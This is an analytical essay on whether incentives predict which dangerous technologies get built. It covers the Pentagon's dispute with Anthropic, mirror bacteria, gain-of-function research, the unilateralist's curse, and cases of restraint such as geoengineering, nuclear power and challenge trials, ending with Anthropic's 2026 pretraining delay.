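OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Hegseth's January instruction required an "any lawful use" clause in such contracts, so OpenAI presumably accepted one, but it may also have negotiated its own limits. Hegseth said other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but he was pressing Anthropic to give in at the time, so his remark is weak evidence about what those vendors agreed to.

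One company's refusal is therefore unlikely to keep a technology from a government that has other suppliers. Suppose four companies could build a system, and each has a 70 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is only 24 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In practice, they influence one another. A refusal makes the contract more attractive to the remaining companies, which then have one fewer competitor. But it may also encourage employees at other companies to object. Staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

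The Pentagon's response may affect other companies more than the refusal did. Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million, but the company says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. However, Amodei said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and told employees that Anthropic's app had risen to second place in the App Store. Judges cited both remarks in an April order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Anthropic had reason to reassure customers and to emphasise its losses in court, so the true cost is uncertain.

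Other companies can see that they may lose far more than the contract if they refuse a military customer. Anthropic made this argument in its request for a rehearing, saying that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, a company that wants to limit military use of its technology may find it safer never to sell to the Pentagon. Only companies that can do without the Pentagon's money could do this, and the Pentagon would then buy from companies that set fewer limits.

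## Dangerous technologies with little commercial or military demand

A government that wants a weapon can usually find a company to build it, even after one supplier has refused. But some dangerous technologies have neither a likely market nor a military use. They seem unlikely to be built, so their expected harm also seems small.

But people can develop dangerous technologies without customers. Scientists build things out of curiosity or to be first, and agencies that fund basic research do not require a product. A group with an extreme ideology may want the harm itself, as Aum Shinrikyo did. People also make dangerous things by accident. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that while trying to make a virus that would leave mice infertile, they had produced a mousepox virus that killed many vaccinated mice.

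Analysts can estimate the size of a market, but they have no similar way to estimate how badly someone wants to be first. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, which a forecast based on hospital demand would have missed. Most of his field thought the work reckless, and a Chinese court later found that he had been seeking fame and profit and sentenced him to three years in prison.

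### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things are chiral, which means that, like a hand, they cannot be rotated to match their mirror image. Life on Earth almost always uses the same one of the two versions of each molecule. For example, proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed.

Nobody has made a mirror organism. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), evolution could not produce one because it works in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. Someone would have to build one in a laboratory, which WHO expects to take at least another decade. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

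A mirror bacterium would probably work normally internally, but scientists fear that other living things might be unable to fight it. Immune systems recognise and break down bacteria with molecules that fit targets of the usual handedness. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, at first saw no problem, since mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he found that the earlier steps, in which immune cells detect an invader and take hold of it, also depend on handedness. People born without one important part of the immune system often die young, and a mirror infection might defeat several parts at once.

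Viruses that normally kill bacteria would almost certainly be unable to infect mirror bacteria. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate, says this is "absolutely 100 percent sure" in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). Mirror bacteria might struggle to find food, because much of what other organisms leave behind would have the wrong handedness, but some bacteria can live on simple nutrients that have no handedness. Few existing antibiotics would work against them. WHO thinks that doctors might eventually develop treatments for people, but that nobody could protect every other species at risk.

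An army could not aim a mirror organism or keep it away from its own country's people and farms. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and which some people once hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. WHO sees few benefits from mirror life beyond satisfying "scientific curiosity and technical ambitions".

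### Curiosity and public grants

Curiosity and ambition were enough to start the work. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting, high-risk projects for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research. They chose mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, a biologist who attended, told Ornes. They hoped to learn how to design cells and perhaps how life began, and they thought the bacteria might one day make drugs.

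The NSF then gave a group of researchers a grant to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts the grant at $3 million, while Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026) puts it at $4 million. Public funders in China and Europe also supported mirror biology. These are small sums, and no company or army had asked for mirror cells.

Two chemists at Purdue University had already warned in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. But no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist attended the 2019 meeting. Glass says chemists also did not know how far biologists had got with building cells, and biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become.

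The reversal began in 2019, when Open Philanthropy, a charity now called Coefficient Giving that had been studying catastrophic biological risks, started funding work by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt that included mirror life. Esvelt took his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman in 2022, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked leading ecologists and immunologists, who could not reassure him either. A larger group then spent months trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

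In December 2024, 38 scientists from around the world published a warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They said nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and they asked funders not to support such work. The signatories included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the NSF grant and was embarrassed not to have noticed the risk.

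Some of these scientists gave up a goal they had pursued for years. It probably helped that no investor had put money into mirror bacteria and no government feared that a rival would get them first. As of October 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody still trying to make them.

### The market for mirror-image molecules

Individual mirror-image molecules do have commercial value. The body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down and the immune system may overlook them, so they could make longer-lasting drugs with fewer side effects. Companies such as SynX Therapeutics are working on them. WHO does not consider the molecules a focus of concern, because they cannot reproduce. The J. Craig Venter Institute, where Glass works, says in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that research on the molecules should continue and "does not directly enable" anyone to create mirror bacteria.

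The best commercial argument for building a mirror bacterium is that it could in theory produce such molecules. But chemists can already make many of them without living cells, and WHO expects that better chemistry could supply enough for medicine.

The mirror ribosome is the difficult case. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, and a mirror version might make mirror proteins more efficiently than chemical synthesis does. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks it is worth developing for that reason and sees a fundamental gap between a molecular tool and a living organism. Adamala thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward once someone had the ribosome. Both could be partly right, since the ribosome could be useful in itself and still remove one of the main obstacles to something more dangerous.

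Nobody is close to building a mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, a co-founder of SynX, says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that scientists have neither the ingredients nor the recipe. Nobody has made a synthetic ribosome of either handedness that works well enough for a cell. Oehm still wants a limit on research well before the point of making a mirror organism, because if the limit is set just before disaster, crossing it even slightly puts the world at risk.

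An analyst who considered only the demand for mirror bacteria would overlook most of the money that could bring them closer. Drug companies want mirror molecules, and other biologists want to build ordinary cells from scratch for unrelated reasons. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report warned that well-meant research would probably lead to mirror life if nobody raised serious concerns. Glass can imagine a future drug company promising that its mirror organism is perfectly safe because it will stay contained.

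### Scientists who doubt the danger

Some scientists think mirror organisms are too far off to worry about. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, quotes one expert who takes the threat "not at all" seriously because nobody has come close to making one. That is a good reason not to panic, but it does not show that a mirror organism would be harmless. A limit is also easier to adopt while the technology is far off, because fewer people have built careers or companies on the work.

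Others doubt that mirror bacteria would thrive. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" against natural bacteria. He ranks harm from mirror bacteria at about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants more research.

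David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, disputes the claims about immunity. Short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Perrin also says several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and he expects drug-resistant germs to be a greater danger. Other scientists point out that sugars on cell surfaces, including those of some pathogens, already exist in both forms, and that the immune system can recognise both.

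The animal studies are evidence that the immune system can detect mirror molecules, but a response to a short chain does not show that the body could destroy a living mirror cell that keeps dividing. Ireland reports computer simulations in which few existing antibiotics worked on mirror targets, and even if Perrin is right about hospital patients, it would not be possible to treat a forest with antibiotics.

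The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work. These experiments could settle part of the dispute without making mirror bacteria easier to create, but finding out how the bacteria would spread through soil or oceans would require the bacteria themselves.

### Rules and promises in 2026

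The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, held a two-day workshop on mirror biology in September 2025. Speakers thought mirror molecules offered substantial benefits and few risks, but they disagreed about mirror organisms. According to *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), some suggested the mirror ribosome as a red line, while others expected large technical hurdles to remain after it. Several wanted researchers to agree on clear milestones at which to stop and review the evidence. The workshop did not try to reach a consensus.

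The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up by some of the 2024 signatories, requested the workshop. The fund, whose backers include Coefficient Giving, also helps staff an international policy group that the Carnegie Endowment is convening. Much of the discussion is therefore linked to the people who raised the alarm. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently reviewed the 2024 warning and supported its main findings, which is better evidence than further agreement among the same scientists.

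UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, but cannot enforce it. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other private funders have said they will not pay for research leading to a mirror microorganism. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international guardrails well before the organism becomes possible. Other proposals would ban mirror cells under the Biological Weapons Convention or limit how much mirror DNA companies may sell.

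These are mostly promises and recommendations. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not adopted even the simplest moratorium, one on research aimed directly at mirror life. Zhu and others consider a broad moratorium on early research premature because it might block useful medicines. Banning only the organism itself would meet most of that objection.

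The wording of a restriction matters a great deal. Alta Charo, a law professor who spoke at the workshop, recalled that some bans on human cloning in the 1990s also covered ordinary laboratory work because legislators had defined cloning badly. She warned that a moratorium with no stated conditions for ending it amounts to a ban. American officials listed gene editing among weapons of mass destruction in a 2016 threat assessment, then gradually dropped it from later ones. An early alarm can be mistaken, so a restriction should specify what evidence would lift it.

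### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Unlike mirror bacteria, pathogens with new and dangerous abilities already exist in laboratories. "Gain-of-function" research gives an organism an ability it lacked. Most of this work is harmless, such as engineering bacteria to produce a useful protein. The controversial experiments are those that could make a human pathogen deadlier or better at spreading.

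The best-known case concerns H5N1 bird flu, which has killed about half of the people with recorded infections but rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Netherlands, produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both, but the government learned of the experiments only when the researchers submitted their results for publication. Its biosecurity advisers first recommended withholding the exact mutations from the public, and later supported publishing revised papers.

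Public health agencies funded this work for the knowledge it would produce. Vaccine makers did not commission it, and no military was seeking the virus. Defenders say such experiments show which natural viruses are closest to causing a pandemic, so that officials can watch for them and prepare vaccines. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who served on the advisory board, told the National Academies workshop that the question was important enough to justify the bird flu experiments, whatever one thought about publishing them. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has argued that safer experiments could answer many of the same questions.

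Neither side can reliably quantify its case. Imperiale said that estimates of the risk of an escape are very uncertain, partly because nobody knows whether laboratories report every accident, and that benefits may take decades to appear. He would ask whether an experiment addresses a problem that matters to humanity, whether a less dangerous method could answer it, and whether the laboratory can do the work safely. Gerald Epstein of RAND objected that risks and benefits can't be weighed this way if an experiment could end multicellular life. Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify that risk.

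US policy has changed several times. In 2014 the government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. A broader policy from 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, requiring officials to revise or replace that policy within 120 days. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime and ended such funding for work in China, Iran and other countries of concern. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The government did not issue the new policy by the September 2025 deadline.

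The order works mainly because the government pays for the research. A privately funded company has no grant to lose, so the order also asked officials for a strategy to govern research that isn't federally funded. Charo pointed out that the federal government loses influence over science as it funds less of it. Cutting federal research budgets could therefore weaken the easiest way to control dangerous experiments.

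### One laboratory out of twenty

It takes only one willing developer to build a dangerous technology, just as it takes only one willing company to fill a military contract. Suppose 20 laboratories could each carry out a dangerous experiment, and each independently has a 3 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 refrain is 0.97^20, or about 0.54, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 46 per cent.

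| Laboratories able to do it | Chance that each goes ahead | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 26% |
| 20 | 3% | 46% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can arise even when no one is reckless. Suppose the experiment would do 10 units of net harm, and each laboratory honestly estimates its value, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 5.3 units. The laboratories are right on average, but each has about a 3 per cent chance of concluding that the experiment would do good. The laboratory with the most optimistic estimate therefore determines whether the experiment is run.

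If the laboratories pooled their estimates, the average would have a standard deviation of only about 1.2, and they would almost never approve the experiment. Bostrom and his co-authors therefore suggest that people who could act alone should give weight to the others' views. But pooling reduces only independent errors. The biologists at the 2019 meeting consulted one another and still agreed on a mistake, because they all lacked the same expertise.

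The 46 per cent figure also holds only if each laboratory can fund itself. If all 20 rely on one funder that has a 3 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that anyone proceeds is 3 per cent. If there are 20 funders, each deciding independently with the same 3 per cent chance, it is 46 per cent again. Cuéllar and colleagues therefore want as many funders as possible to make the same promise, because a researcher turned down by one may try another.

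### When early restriction is cheap

Restricting a technology costs little when it has few uses and a clear rule can separate it from useful related work. Suppose a ban on mirror bacteria would cost the world $1 billion in lost benefits, and an outbreak would do $16 trillion of damage, the cost of Covid-19 to the United States in the estimate cited earlier. The ban would be worth it if it reduced the chance of an outbreak by at least one in 16,000. If the ban also covered mirror ribosomes and cost $100 billion in lost or delayed medicines, it would have to reduce the chance by at least one in 160. Someone who shares Ellington's doubts could reasonably accept the narrow ban and oppose the broad one.

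Enforcement is also easier while the technology is expensive. Cuéllar and colleagues expect mirror bacteria to take ten or more years, but think that an investment of $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might bring them sooner. Few funders could spend that much, so a handful of refusals would make a large difference. The UN board expects progress to reduce the cost and complexity of making mirror life, which would increase the number of people who might try. A promise by large funders could become useless once a single university department can afford the work.

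Pathogen research has already reached that stage. The horsepox virus described earlier cost about $100,000 to make, which many laboratories could raise without a special grant. Much of the equipment and knowledge is also used in ordinary vaccine research, so a broad ban would hinder that research and a narrow one would be easy to evade. In such a field, weak commercial demand gives little protection and removes some of the usual warnings. Companies have to persuade investors and advertise to customers, and rivals spy on what armies buy, but a small team with a grant may attract no attention until it sends its results to a journal.

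## Technologies that were wanted but not built

Biologists set out to make mirror bacteria although there was no commercial demand for them. Other technologies go unbuilt even though people could gain a great deal from them, and these test incentive analysis more directly. If strong incentives nearly always led to development, such cases would be rare, and most would have a mundane explanation, such as a machine that didn't work.

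### What counts as a resisted temptation

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which someone might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of concerns about harm that would not directly affect them. This definition excludes companies that drop a product because it would lose money. It also excludes armies that give up a weapon they find useless, which rules out much of the history of radiological weapons.

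AI Impacts' list *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes many candidates that nobody has checked, such as airships, genetically modified crops and nuclear explosions for construction. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, has investigated three cases in detail in reports titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023).

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Main cause of restraint |
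|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries and international organisations | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power | Some countries, including the United States, Germany and Italy | Billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands or tens of thousands of lives | Local protests grew into national movements, regulation raised costs, and voters and politicians reacted to accidents |
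| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | Trillions of dollars and at least hundreds of thousands of lives during Covid-19 | Ethics boards face blame for harm but get little credit for success |

### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the planet's climate to counteract global warming. In the most discussed method, aircraft would release particles in the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with up to about $100 billion in indirect costs, such as weaker solar power.

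The benefit to any one builder is much smaller than the benefit to the world. A large country might gain about $10 billion a year, at most a hundredth of the global total. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. An oil company might keep its market longer, but it would risk a public backlash.

Scientists proposed geoengineering in 1974 and then mostly avoided it. The climate scientist Jessica Wan says it was "pretty taboo for a long time" because people thought it would discourage cuts in emissions (quoted in O'Callaghan 2026, *'It's extremely controversial'*). Researchers published one or two papers a year until 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year.

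Between 2010 and 2023, researchers twice tried to run outdoor tests of stratospheric particles for cooling the planet, and neither test took place. Most climate scientists opposed the work, so public agencies rarely funded it, and environmental groups campaigned against the proposed tests. Governments will not use the method without evidence that it is safe, but opponents block the experiments that could provide it, partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe.

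A simpler explanation for part of this is that a government loses little by waiting, because the particles would take effect within months or years and warming is not yet very expensive. But a government that planned to wait would still want the research, and few have paid for it.

### Nuclear power

France, which has little oil, turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and now gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from it. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. The German government decided to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the last German plants closed in April 2023.

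Nuclear power plants became too expensive to build in the United States, though the country never rejected nuclear power. In the early 1960s, protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California, and campaigns like theirs grew into national organisations. They could not defeat nuclear power in national politics, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while plants were half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts cannot tell whether activists planned this or whether the regulator had no reason to want new plants.

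AI Impacts estimates what the country gave up by assuming that nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal under different rules. A fifth of American electricity is about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. Replacing that much coal power with nuclear power would save $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 early deaths. Replacing natural gas would save around 2,000 lives but almost no money. Gas has taken over much of coal's share since 2010, so an electricity company would now gain little from nuclear power even under the rules AI Impacts assumes.

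Germany is better evidence of restraint. It closed nuclear plants that were already working, so construction costs cannot explain the decision. Closing half of them added about $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and air pollution caused another 1,100 deaths a year. The closures avoided nuclear waste and accident risks worth about $0.2 billion a year.

### Vaccine challenge trials

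In a challenge trial, volunteers receive a vaccine and researchers then deliberately expose them to the disease. In an ordinary trial, researchers have to wait until enough participants catch it naturally. Researchers have run challenge trials for malaria, influenza, cholera and many other diseases, but in the United States an ethics committee called an institutional review board has to approve each one. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries volunteered for one. The first Covid-19 challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

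AI Impacts blames the boards' incentives. A board faces criticism if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but gets no credit for the lives that an early vaccine saves. Researchers also cannot appeal against a board's decisions.

AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines two months sooner and saved the United States between $0.8 trillion and $1.8 trillion. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that estimates a saving of one to eight months. *A bioethical case against using human challenge trials for COVID-19* (2021) argues that the trials might not have saved any time.

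The doubt is reasonable even on AI Impacts' own figures. AI Impacts assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, but it also says that preparation takes at least eight months, so they would have had to start by November 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. If they had started in January 2020 and taken eight months, a two-month trial would have ended in November, when Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial.

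### Who could have kept the gains

The totals in these case studies are enormous, but most of the money would have gone to people who had no say in the decision. AI Impacts' later summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. It is unclear whether the real temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Pfizer, for example, might have sold about as many doses if its vaccine had arrived two months earlier, because demand was not changing that quickly.

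A forecaster who counted only the developer's expected gains would therefore have been less surprised by these cases than the totals suggest. Two of the three technologies also exist, since France built its reactors and researchers ran challenge trials for other diseases. Only geoengineering has not been used at full scale anywhere.

### Maas's longer list

Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI, collected a wider range of cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog. Some of the technologies arrived decades or centuries later than they could have. People considered others but abandoned them.

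| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| **Delayed** | |
| Nobody noticed an easy improvement | The flying shuttle, which reached weaving in 1733, after about five thousand years |
| Doubt about the law | Mechanised sawmills in England, which many people wrongly believed Parliament had banned |
| Local taste | Electric cars in the United States, which lost buyers in the early 1900s as petrol cars came to seem more masculine |
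| Government policy | Guns in Tokugawa Japan |
| Infighting | India's nuclear weapons and the first Soviet long-range missiles |
| Earlier technical choices | Neural networks, after money and hardware had gone to other kinds of AI |
| **Abandoned** | |
| Risks and treaties | Weather weapons of the Vietnam era and several American plans for missile defence in space |
| Conflicts of interest among officials | French hovertrains |
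| Risk and cost | Nuclear-powered aircraft |
| A funder's change of priorities | DARPA's ten-year programme to build thinking machines |

Maas also lists radiological weapons, Teller's 10-gigaton bomb and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. States have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

Few of the delays were deliberate. The flying shuttle came late because nobody had thought of it. Such delays still count against incentive analysis, because for thousands of years people would have paid for a faster loom and no one supplied it.

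### Why unbuilt technologies are easy to forget

Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens. People remember the dangerous weapons that states built and the treaties that failed to stop them, but pay little attention to cancelled projects, some of which left no public record.

The effect could be large. Suppose that people strongly wanted 100 technologies and built 60 of them. If historians remember 90 per cent of those 60 and 20 per cent of the other 40, they will know of 54 technologies that were built and 8 that were not. They will conclude that strong demand leads to development 87 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

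Maas's list cannot give the true figure, though, because he, like AI Impacts, searched for technologies that nobody built. A fair count, which neither attempted, would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the proposals that reached a weapons committee in a given year, and follow every item on it.

### Whether the incentive was ever real

A sceptic can reply that many of these projects were impractical. The United States spent nearly 15 years and about $1 billion on nuclear-powered aircraft before President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961 because it had little prospect of success. An air force would have wanted a bomber that could stay up for days, but nobody could build a good one, so the cancellation was not an act of restraint.

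Maas thinks that when a state gives up a technology, people are too quick to assume that it was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. He accepts that cost or doubts about viability explain some cases. He attributes others to infighting, political instability or diplomatic bargaining, and only a few to real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure.

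One way to check whether a technology was abandoned because it was unworkable is to ask whether anyone else made it work. South Korea built nuclear reactors for about a quarter of what they cost in the United States, so technical limits on cost don't explain why American companies stopped building them. Every state that gave up a nuclear weapons programme after 1945 knew that such bombs worked, so doubts about feasibility don't explain those decisions either. No country has put a nuclear-powered aircraft into service, so that technology probably was unworkable.

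The check is limited because the best proof that a technology was practical is that somebody built it. The clearest cases of restraint are therefore always ones in which someone else did not hold back. If every country had turned down nuclear power in 1950, sceptics today might well say that it would never have worked.

### Can Bostrom's claim be tested?

Bostrom claimed in 2002 that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Nielsen objected that public opposition can change that potential. In Nielsen's nuclear example, no law banned the technologies in question, but opposition slowed the whole field, and engineers explored far fewer designs than they might have.

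AI Impacts describes how this can become permanent. Builders usually learn to make a thing more cheaply as they make more of it, and the cost of reactors fell this way until about 1970. After that, opposition and regulation reduced the number of plants, so builders learned less and costs stayed high. An analyst who measured the commercial potential of nuclear power in 1990 would have found very little, partly because of protests twenty years earlier.

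A fair test of Bostrom's claim therefore needs an estimate made before the opposition began. Someone who predicted in 1965 that American companies would keep building reactors for the rest of the century would have been wrong, because they started almost none after 1978.

Even so, none of the three AI Impacts cases refutes Bostrom's claim. He wrote about preventing development altogether, and several countries developed nuclear power. He also meant technologies that need no rare materials or large plants, whereas reactors need both. Geoengineering had hardly any paying customers, and challenge trials were only slowed. Human genetic engineering and new recreational drugs, two candidates that AI Impacts did not examine, would be fairer tests because small laboratories could attempt either and many people might pay for the results.

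Nielsen's point matters more to a forecaster than the wording of the claim, because demand can rise or fall during the period a forecast covers. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) reports that technology companies are now among the main backers of an American nuclear revival because they want power for data centres. It also warns that local opposition could return if communities have to bear all the risks.

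### Companies that want to cool the planet

Geoengineering now has commercial backers as well. Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants to sell to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). *Chilling effect* (Daily Tribune, 2026) notes that the technology is untested and that scientists worry about disrupted weather and the profit motive. A smaller company, Make Sunsets, sells "cooling credits" to the public. It has enough cash for 13 months (Kloosterman, 2026, *What happened to Make Sunsets?*), so it has probably not found many buyers.

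Stardust's investors are betting that governments will change their minds. The $75 million would pay for less than a tenth of one year's cooling even at AI Impacts' lowest cost estimate, so the company can develop a product but cannot use it on a large scale without government funding. Governments can therefore refuse, and Stardust has a reason to lobby them, which no company had when the subject was taboo.

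The taboo is weakening in other ways. *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that researchers, advocates and funders met in Iceland in November 2026 to discuss deliberate changes to the climate. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) finds that states and companies increasingly seem to want geoengineering for a strategic advantage, which would add rivalry to the commercial motive.

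Bostrom warned in 2019 against forms of geoengineering that would let random individuals change the climate drastically. That danger looks smaller than geoengineering's low price suggests. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports one researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. If so, whether geoengineering gets built depends mostly on a few large governments, which have held back for about fifty years.

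### Anthropic's six-week delay

AI companies have a much stronger commercial motive, yet one of them has slowed down by choice. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that no particular incident prompted the decision and that more than 100 technical staff moved to safety-related projects.

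The delay will probably postpone dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the median effect at two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and the next model will start later but with better methods.

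Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. This should achieve more, because the wait would recur with every model. Lifland expects that repeating it throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These estimates all come from one model of AI progress and are highly uncertain, but they all suggest that a company can make a visible sacrifice without much changing when a technology arrives.

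It is also hard to say how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also argues that responsible practices attract staff and sometimes customers, and that competitors then copy them. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). The shares had been volatile and the essay contained other news, so the rise does not measure what Anthropic gave up by delaying, but investors evidently did not panic. By AI Impacts' definition, the decision is a resisted temptation only to the extent that Anthropic was protecting other people and not its own secrets and reputation.

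OpenAI's pause earlier in the year looks more like the reaction to Fukushima. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause training its models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes of pace were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

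### What made restraint easier, and how AI compares

Maas and AI Impacts both ask which features of past cases AI shares. The table combines their answers with the position in late 2026.

| Feature that helped restraint | Where it helped | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| No profitable product until the work is finished | Geoengineering | No. Companies sell each model while they develop the next |
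| One institution in control | Some weapons programmes | No. Several companies compete, in more than one country |
| Gains that no single developer can keep | Geoengineering, and the cleaner air from nuclear power | Mostly no. Developers expect very large revenues |
| Opposition from experts at an early stage | Geoengineering before 2006 | Partly. Some AI researchers have called for a slowdown, but thousands of careers already depend on the field |
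| Large, visible facilities | Nuclear power | Partly. Data centres are easy to see, but outsiders cannot easily tell what they are training |
| Regulators who gain nothing by saying yes | Challenge trials | Not reliably. Amodei has proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous models |
| Accidents that turned opinion | Nuclear power and medical experiments | Partly. The 2026 breach changed one company's plans for a time |

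Commercial incentives are the most discouraging difference between AI and the technologies that were not built. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion, while geoengineering companies are still looking for a government that will buy. Karpf nevertheless denies that any AI future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. AI's most useful feature for regulators is its dependence on large data centres, which they can at least find. If developers learn to train dangerous systems on little equipment, the history of nuclear power will be a much poorer guide to AI.

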